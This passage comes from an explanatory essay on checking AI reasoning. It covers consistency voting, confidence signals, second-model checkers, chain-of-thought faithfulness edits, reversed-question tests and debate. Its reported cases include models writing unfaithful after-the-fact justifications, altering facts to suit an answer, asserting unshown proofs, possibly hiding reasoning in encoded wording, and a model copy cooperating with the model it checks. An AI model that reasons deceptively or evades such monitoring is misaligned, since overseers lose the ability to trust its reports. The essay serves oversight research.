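The drug argument could easily produce a self-consistent error if the AI system makes the same mistake about chance every time. The vote would then be unanimous and the semantic entropy zero. The reasons may vary more than the verdict, with one answer citing the halving, another the 2,000 patients and another an invented probability. A tester who compares only the verdicts will miss this variation, so the reasons are worth comparing too.

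Even strong agreement may add little information on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected by asking each question 50 times. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent across all GPQA questions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, but when it did, its majority answer was right 64 percent of the time.

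The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller model but wasn't more accurate. A few answers in the GPQA key may also be wrong, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Both models chose option D less often than the others, regardless of its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56 percent. A tester who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between attempts.

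### Switching reasoning on and off

Ding did not study models trained to write long reasoning traces before they answer. Comparing such models with others is difficult because they usually also differ in size and training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. Its 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions answered each of 1,171 questions eight times in each mode.

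Althoubi measured how much the wrong answers to a question resembled each other with a collision index:

*C* = Σ*ₐ* *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Here *n* is the total number of wrong answers and *nₐ* is the number of times the wrong answer *a* occurs. Suppose a model gets a question right three times and wrong five times, and four of the five wrong answers are identical. The index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6, so two of the wrong answers picked at random have a 60 percent chance of matching. The index is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same.

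| Questions | 8 billion parameters, reasoning off → on | 32 billion parameters, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

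The index rose in all ten comparisons. Four of the rises are small enough, given the number of questions, that chance could explain each one individually, so the main evidence is that all ten go in the same direction. Because reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

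Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The average share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. Similar wrong answers make voting less useful, but reasoning leaves fewer questions on which they can win the vote, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers instead of using a single answer reduced errors by about a quarter on average, both for four models that reasoned and for four that didn't, counting Qwen3's two modes separately.

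The effects did not fully cancel when Althoubi used agreement to tell right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets combined. The larger model's scores fell by similar amounts, although results on individual sets were mixed. These scores are much higher than the 0.46 that Tan and colleagues found because they cover all of the model's errors, not only the ones it repeats every time. Agreement is still useful with reasoning models, but they are more likely to repeat a wrong answer when asked again.

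### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

A tester can ask the model how confident it is instead of asking the same question many times. Pawitan and Holmes (2024) found in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral strongly overstated their confidence. Asking the models to reconsider did not reliably help, since their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first.

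A tester with access to a model's probabilities can also check the probability the model assigned to the word or letter it chose. In a variant called P(True), the tester asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to "True". Ding compared some of these signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences don't show which signal is best. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) also detected self-consistent errors less well, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors.

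Answer probabilities are especially hard to interpret after a model has written out its reasoning. Bahuguna examined answers from Qwen2.5-7B that differed from its own most common answer to the same question. Even for these answers, the model typically assigned the letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. It had already written an argument for that letter, so the probability mostly reflected the argument's conclusion.

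In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects, asking for only a letter in one condition and for step-by-step reasoning followed by a letter in the other. Reasoning raised the probability the models assigned to their chosen answers, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Part of that difference may arise because right answers already had higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. But Fu and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's probability for its answers and how often those answers are right. When the models reasoned, this error rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, because reasoning also made GPT-4o more accurate. On questions where reasoning did not change a model's answer, the error rose for all seven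 models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09). These are older models, and the strongest of them changed least.

In one case, a model had to say which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then correctly chose a slow heartbeat as the answer. The probability it gave that answer was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the written argument supports the answer.

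A higher probability can sometimes count against an answer. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight on answer probability was positive with reasoning off (+0.129) and negative with reasoning on (−0.176). If the reasoning has committed the model to an answer, a very high probability may only reflect how firmly it is committed. But each weight depends on the other five signals, so this doesn't prove that a higher answer probability on its own would predict a wrong answer. For the larger model, the weight was negative whether reasoning was on or off.

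*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower stated confidence on problems with several correct solutions. Models may consider more alternatives when looking for several solutions. The experiment measured the models' stated confidence, not the probabilities of their answers.

Expressions of doubt in the reasoning are not a dependable signal either. Althoubi used a high count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" as a sign of error in the smaller Qwen3 model's answers to MATH-500. The AUROC was 0.807, but only 0.474 after adjustment for answer length. The model wrote more on hard problems, and longer answers contain more of these words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment on human readers, who noticed fewer errors in reasoning when it sounded certain, although they did not report trusting it more.

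These signals did not improve voting either. Althoubi gave more weight to answers with better confidence scores in 280 combinations of methods, models and question sets, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting rarely changed the answer, so it had little chance to help.

### Checks by a second model

If a model keeps repeating its mistakes, a tester could have a different model check its answers. Tan and colleagues found some evidence for this approach: the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a probe to detect errors from a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on the science questions from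 0.79 to 0.87. However, training these probes requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

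The 9.6 and 60 percent figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have fewer possible wrong answers. The important figure for a checker is the share of the first model's errors that it would repeat. If a checker is wrong on 40 percent of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60 percent of those, it will repeat 24 percent of the first model's errors. It can catch the rest only if the first model doesn't persuade it to change its answer.

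Shared errors also distort a checker's ratings of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Ding found that recent models from different companies can make the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. The models' preferences for certain answer letters would explain a match on only about 38 percent of the 14. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 out of 12, which chance could explain.

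Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

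Showing the checker the first model's reasoning can make it more lenient. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8 percent of answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, although only 23.2 percent were correct. It accepted even more when it could read the reasoning. In one example, a model asked to identify the girl in the Green Day song "21 Guns" began by placing the song on the wrong album, and the rest of its reasoning was consistent with that mistake.

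It is therefore safer to have the second model answer the question before it reads the first model's case, as with the second judge described earlier, which was given only the trial's figures and the approval standard. But if the second model's answer also relies on the false assumption that halving a risk rules out chance, it will approve the treatment even without reading the argument. A short program that lists the eight ways to divide three ill patients between two groups would be a better check, because it doesn't rely on that assumption.

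## Altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Many AI models write out their working before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can look like a record of how the model reached its answer even when the model reached it some other way and then wrote an argument for it. To check whether the answer depends on the trace, a tester can edit the trace, have the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes.

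Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. A faithful trace can still be unsound. For example, a model might approve the drug from the small trial because it really does reason from "halved" to "significant" to "meets the standard". Another model might lean towards approving any drug, and then support its verdict with a sound argument from the trial with 100,000 patients in each group. That argument deserves to be accepted, but the trace is unfaithful because the model would have approved the drug after a small trial too.

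Faithfulness, or whether the model used its written argument to reach the answer, matters to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer or hopes to correct a wrong answer by correcting a step in the trace. A judge who can check the argument doesn't need to know whether the model used it.

### Four ways to edit a trace

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Each edit has more than one possible explanation, whichever way the answer goes:

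| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The model didn't need the rest | The model still needed the rest |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the mistake, or noticed and corrected it | The model relied on the mistaken step, or the edit confused it |
| Reword the trace | The model ignored the trace, or the rewording kept everything that mattered | The wording held information, the meaning changed, or the new style was unfamiliar |
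| Replace the trace with dots | The model didn't need the words | The model needed the words, or the dots confused it |

The main model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with traces that averaged four sentences. When the researchers cut the traces short, the results varied widely. The trace changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace, so the trace did little to help. In algebra, the trace raised its accuracy from 28 to 43 percent.

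A trace can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, cutting the trace affected answers more than it did on any other set except algebra, but writing a trace raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent.

Lanham and colleagues had another model insert a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 percent. After the edit changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The mistakes affected the algebra and logic answers most, as the cuts had. However, the researchers judged about 80 percent or more of the inserted mistakes plausible, not all of them, so some unchanged answers may reflect a poor edit.

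For the rewording test, a model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the beginning of the trace, and the original model wrote the rest. The researchers didn't paraphrase the ending because it almost always states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the whole trace with dots gave no improvement over no trace, so extra computing time didn't explain the trace's benefit either.

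Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's. A more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so it may not need a trace that a less capable model needs. The researchers had no independent record of the models' real reasoning to compare with these results.

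### Longer traces and harder problems

Models trained to reason at length depend heavily on their traces when the problems are hard. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition. The researchers also cut that model's AIME traces short and made it answer immediately:

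| Share of the trace kept | Right answers | Problems where the kept part already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two right-hand columns rise together, as they should if the model computes its answers in the trace. If the answers had been fixed from the start, the model would have done much better with a quarter of the text.

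On easy problems, a model may continue writing out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that the answer was fixed well before the visible reasoning ended.

Even on hard problems, some parts of a trace matter much more than others. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by changing 20 percent of the numbers in its traces by up to five. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the point where it had settled on that answer, and in 95 percent when they came after. The text after that point often challenged or rechecked the answer but had little effect on it, so a judge who finds such checking reassuring may be giving it too much credit.

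Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a similar finding from 2025, that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in open models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. It is hard to say how far these results apply to the best commercial models, because outside testers can't cut or corrupt those models' raw traces, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish.

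### Models that correct the inserted mistake

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts hints into reasoning traces, and suggests that if the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using the trace to reach it. An unchanged answer could also mean that the model processed the hint and rejected it.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning traces of nine open models at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and let each model continue eight times. The insertions included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer at least five times out of eight on nearly every problem.

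One problem involved putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number. The researchers inserted a false claim into the model's reasoning, that the new number is always 10 more than nine times the original. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. Its answer stayed the same because it had read the inserted claim and rejected it.

The length of the remaining trace can help distinguish these explanations. In eight of the nine models, an invented fact made the trace 11 to 66 percent longer, not counting the insertion itself, whereas a correct step written by another model added at most 14 percent. The extra text suggests that the models were dealing with the false claim. The ninth model's traces became several times longer after every kind of edit, so their length is little help in judging how it responded to any particular kind.

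Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved and traces that led to the right answer. The models therefore had a good chance of recovering, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model starts with a wrong answer and argues for it.

If a tester alters a model's reasoning and makes it answer immediately, the model has no chance to recover. In an experiment with a small model, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) inserted a claimed correction and a wrong answer into reasoning traces that had already reached the right answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the inserted answer 64.4 percent of the time. This shows that the model was sensitive to the insertion, but not that it would have kept the wrong answer if it had continued reasoning.

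The model may also just copy the last answer it sees. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final answer lines. These are the shares of correct answers from models with three and eight billion parameters:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100%, 100% | 40%, 35% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95%, 99% | 2%, 5% |

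When the answer line was correct, bad reasoning did almost no harm. Good reasoning gave some protection against a wrong answer line, so these small models weren't relying on that line alone. But a tester who corrupted the steps and left the correct answer line in place could conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, when it had copied the answer. Removing the answer line before the test avoids much of this problem.

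### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a trace tests the model that wrote it, whereas the style-only rewrites described earlier test a judge. A model is paraphrase invariant if it behaves and performs much the same after someone rewords its reasoning.

Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any of their other edits, although it was meant to be harmless. The rewriting model had removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15 percent of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, compared with only about 8 percent of the sentences the tested model wrote after a rewording. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22 to 62 percent shorter, while the other two wrote much longer ones.

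The models seem to have continued in the more confident style and checked their work less, which would explain the result without a secret code in the original wording. In a separate test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early rewording raised the share of problems that most continuations got right by three percentage points. This modestly supports the explanation. Such a rewrite may also change more than the style, since "let me check" can lead a model to check something.

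*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without putting it into readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues consider also requiring paraphrase invariance, but say it is "not totally clear" how far current models meet that requirement.

Von Recum's results have been cited as evidence that answers are moderately sensitive to changes in the written reasoning. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has been cited as evidence against this, because training a base model on original or paraphrased traces produced similar performance. That is evidence that paraphrased traces are about as useful for training, but the experiment didn't test the effect of rewording a model's trace while it is working on a problem.

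A strong result would require frequent rewording, because a model could reason in a hidden code for several pages and then state its conclusion in plain English. Rewording only the finished text would destroy the code but keep the conclusion. Sheffield and colleagues therefore describe rewording the trace after every step or every few steps. They also suggest letting the paraphraser do more than replace words, for example by changing an unexplained 20-digit number to a random one. Even these measures couldn't rule out hidden reasoning that a model used only rarely. Choosing the paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak model might miss something important and a copy of the model under test might cooperate with it.

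### Reversed questions

A tester can look for unfaithful reasoning without editing the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) separately asked models paired questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X, where one answer had to be yes and the other no. Like the logical rewrites described earlier, this method checks consistency, but the tester also compares the reasons given for each answer.

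Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But it also wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one of those attempts, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

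To exclude random mistakes, the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that kind of comparison had to lean at least five points towards yes or no overall. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

These are some of the results for 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question:

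| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous despite repeated filtering. Ambiguity could explain all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flagged pairs and both of Claude's, but not the roughly 650 from GPT-4o-mini. None of these models is recent, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

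Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024. It sometimes said that it lacked the information to answer when it had the smaller limit, but sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

The models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates. This might happen because changing the order of the question leads the model to recall different facts, in which case the trace could be a faithful record of faulty recall. The researchers consider this less likely, partly because the errors tended to favour the same answer and because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it began reasoning. They call the evidence preliminary. Faulty recall can't explain the pairs in which a model used the same facts but argued differently,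 which made up 18 percent of unfaithful pairs for the typical model.

Like other consistency checks, the test misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. It also misses bad arguments for right answers. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for these in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer, *n* = 1. But it tried only one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which didn't work, and then ruled out every *n* above 1 by citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that its response did not include. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it also judged the step invalid.

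### Checking whether the answer follows the trace

All these methods require the model to generate new answers. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) instead uses existing transcripts and checks only whether the answer fits the written reasoning. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for six problems: reasoning that is missing, too thin, confused or self-contradictory, and answers that reverse the reasoning's conclusion or ignore its main considerations.

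In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to identify which stage of an AI model's development a piece of text came from. Its reasoning favoured "evaluation" at the end, but it answered "pretraining". A reader can see this mismatch without knowing the right answer or how the model works internally.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many edited to contain a known problem. The scanner's precision was 0.96, so few of its warnings were false alarms, but its recall was 0.71, so it missed about three in ten of the cases it should have found. It didn't correctly label any of the five examples of self-contradictory reasoning.

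The scanner flagged between 0 and 26 percent of transcripts from AI safety tests, depending on the model and the test. The highest figure came from Gemini on questions about stages of development, where most of the warnings were for reasoning that was too thin. But Gemini's developer provides only a summary of its reasoning, so the missing steps may have been in the full trace. Some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's flagged transcripts contained no reasoning at all. These warnings show that the available text doesn't support the answer, but they don't show that the model reasoned badly.

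A transcript can also pass the scan when the model wrote its reasons to fit an answer it had already reached. Santano calls consistency necessary but not sufficient for trusting a trace.

### Editing the drug argument

Suppose the AI system's trace for the small drug trial reads:

> One treated patient and two untreated patients fell ill. The treatment halved the risk. That is a significant reduction. The standard requires a significant reduction, so the treatment meets it.

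The scanner should pass this, because the verdict follows the reasoning. If the tester cuts the trace after the first sentence and the system still approves the treatment, it didn't need the later sentences. It might have made the same faulty inference without writing it down, or it might approve almost any drug. The tester could distinguish these possibilities by asking about a drug that did worse than no treatment.

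Changing "two untreated patients" to "one untreated patient" would remove the supposed benefit. But the original question still contains the correct figures, so the system can detect and correct the discrepancy. An ordinary paraphrase would probably keep the ambiguous word "significant", as the plain rewrite did.

A better edit is to replace "significant" with "large" in the third sentence only, remove everything after that sentence, and let the system continue. If it now writes that a large reduction could still be due to chance and rejects the treatment, the ambiguous word probably caused the original verdict. If it still approves the treatment, its answer may not depend on the edited sentence, or it may rest on the assumption that a halving can't happen by chance. Asking the system directly for that probability, as before, would help distinguish these explanations.

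## Hearing the case for the opposite conclusion

A persuasive argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion if the AI system that wrote it can argue just as persuasively for the opposite. To test this, a tester gives the system the same facts in a new conversation and asks for the best case that the conclusion is false. A judge then reads both cases, preferably at similar length and without knowing which came first.

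For the drug trial, the tester would ask for the case that the treatment doesn't meet the approval standard. The system might write:

> Only three patients fell ill. If the treatment did nothing, a result at least this good would still happen half the time. The standard requires a result that is unlikely to be due to chance, so this treatment does not meet it.

A judge who missed the double meaning of "significant" no longer has to find it, because the second case covers whether the result could be due to chance, which the first left out, and includes a figure the judge can check.

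### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose an AI system can make a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. A judge who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false then hears a convincing case for it. If *T* means that the claim is true and *C* that the case is convincing, Bayes' rule gives

P(*T* | *C*) = P(*C* | *T*)P(*T*) / [P(*C* | *T*)P(*T*) + P(*C* | not *T*)P(not *T*)]

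= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

If the system can make a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones, the argument should move the judge only from 50 to 53 percent. The judge should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If the system could make a convincing case for only 10 percent of false claims, the ratio would be 9 and the judge should move to 90 percent. The text might be exactly the same in both situations, so the judge can't tell from the text alone how much weight to give it. Asking for the opposite case helps because one of the two conclusions must be false.

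Suppose the system's success with one case doesn't affect its success with the other. If a claim is true, the case for it will be the only convincing one 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2). If the claim is false, that happens 8 percent of the time. A judge who finds only the case for the claim convincing should therefore put its probability at about 69 percent. But both cases will be convincing 72 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. When that happens, the judge should keep their initial probability, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

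With these numbers, hearing both cases doesn't make the judge right more often. A judge who hears one case and accepts the claim only if the case is convincing is right 55 percent of the time, and so is a judge who hears both and guesses when neither is more convincing. Hearing the second case mainly shows the judge that the first was weak evidence. Accuracy improves only if the two sides expose each other's mistakes, so that false claims become harder to defend.

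### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge and reply to each other over several rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, although the obfuscated arguments described earlier are a possible exception. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

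Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert human judges in that experiment reached up to 88 percent accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later work without a hidden passage, debate didn't consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly. A debate about a hidden passage gives the judge new information, but a person checking an argument may already have the facts and need help with the reasoning.

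### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. They marked a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

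| Judges | Right answers before and after debate | Right answers before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The improvements given in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are differences between final scores after debate and after consultancy. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points.

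The consultancy sessions provide real figures for the calculation above. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 74.7 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7 percent if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. But the judges' first answers were usually right, so a consultant who disagreed was wrong more often (140 sessions) than right (83). Judges switched in about 133 of these sessions, and only about 62 of the switches, or 47 percent, were to the right answer.

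Judges were also overconfident after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer a 50 percent chance. After debate it was 0.231. But debate also gave judges evidence for both sides instead of only one, so it is unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other helped beyond the extra evidence.

### Judges facing unfamiliar science

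In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported on 507 people who judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false statement more tempting.

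When people answered a question, read a debate about it and then answered again, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

The rise after debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 38 of them right before the debate and 53 after it. Since this group started below 50 percent, people who merely abandoned their false beliefs and guessed would also have improved. If all 92 had tossed coins for their second answer, there would have been about a 9 percent chance of at least 53 being right. Accuracy also rose in two other groups that read debates before taking part in a discussion, from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, though neither rise was significant after correction for the number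 of tests. Together with the COVID-19 study, this is fairly good evidence that debate helps people, though probably not by much.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 chose correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for everyone in that analysis. The second "lying machine" experiment had found no such link. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards.

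### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. These are the results for six models that answered without instructions to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
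| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, but the results are mixed. GPT-5.2 improved. Most of the others already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve. Gemma, a small model, answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly beforehand, but did no better than chance after reading a case for the correct answer and a case for an incorrect one.

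In another condition, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a general belief about the subject, which was false half the time. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8 to 60.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent. These scores are harder to interpret because the researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for good reasons. A judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

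Discussion among AI judges can make them less accurate. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three small models each decided whether a solution was correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every set-up, even though the models had a reference answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, the corresponding figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. A tester who wants several AI judges should therefore avoid using copies of one model and collect all the verdicts before sharing any of them with the judges.

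### Arguing for what a model believes

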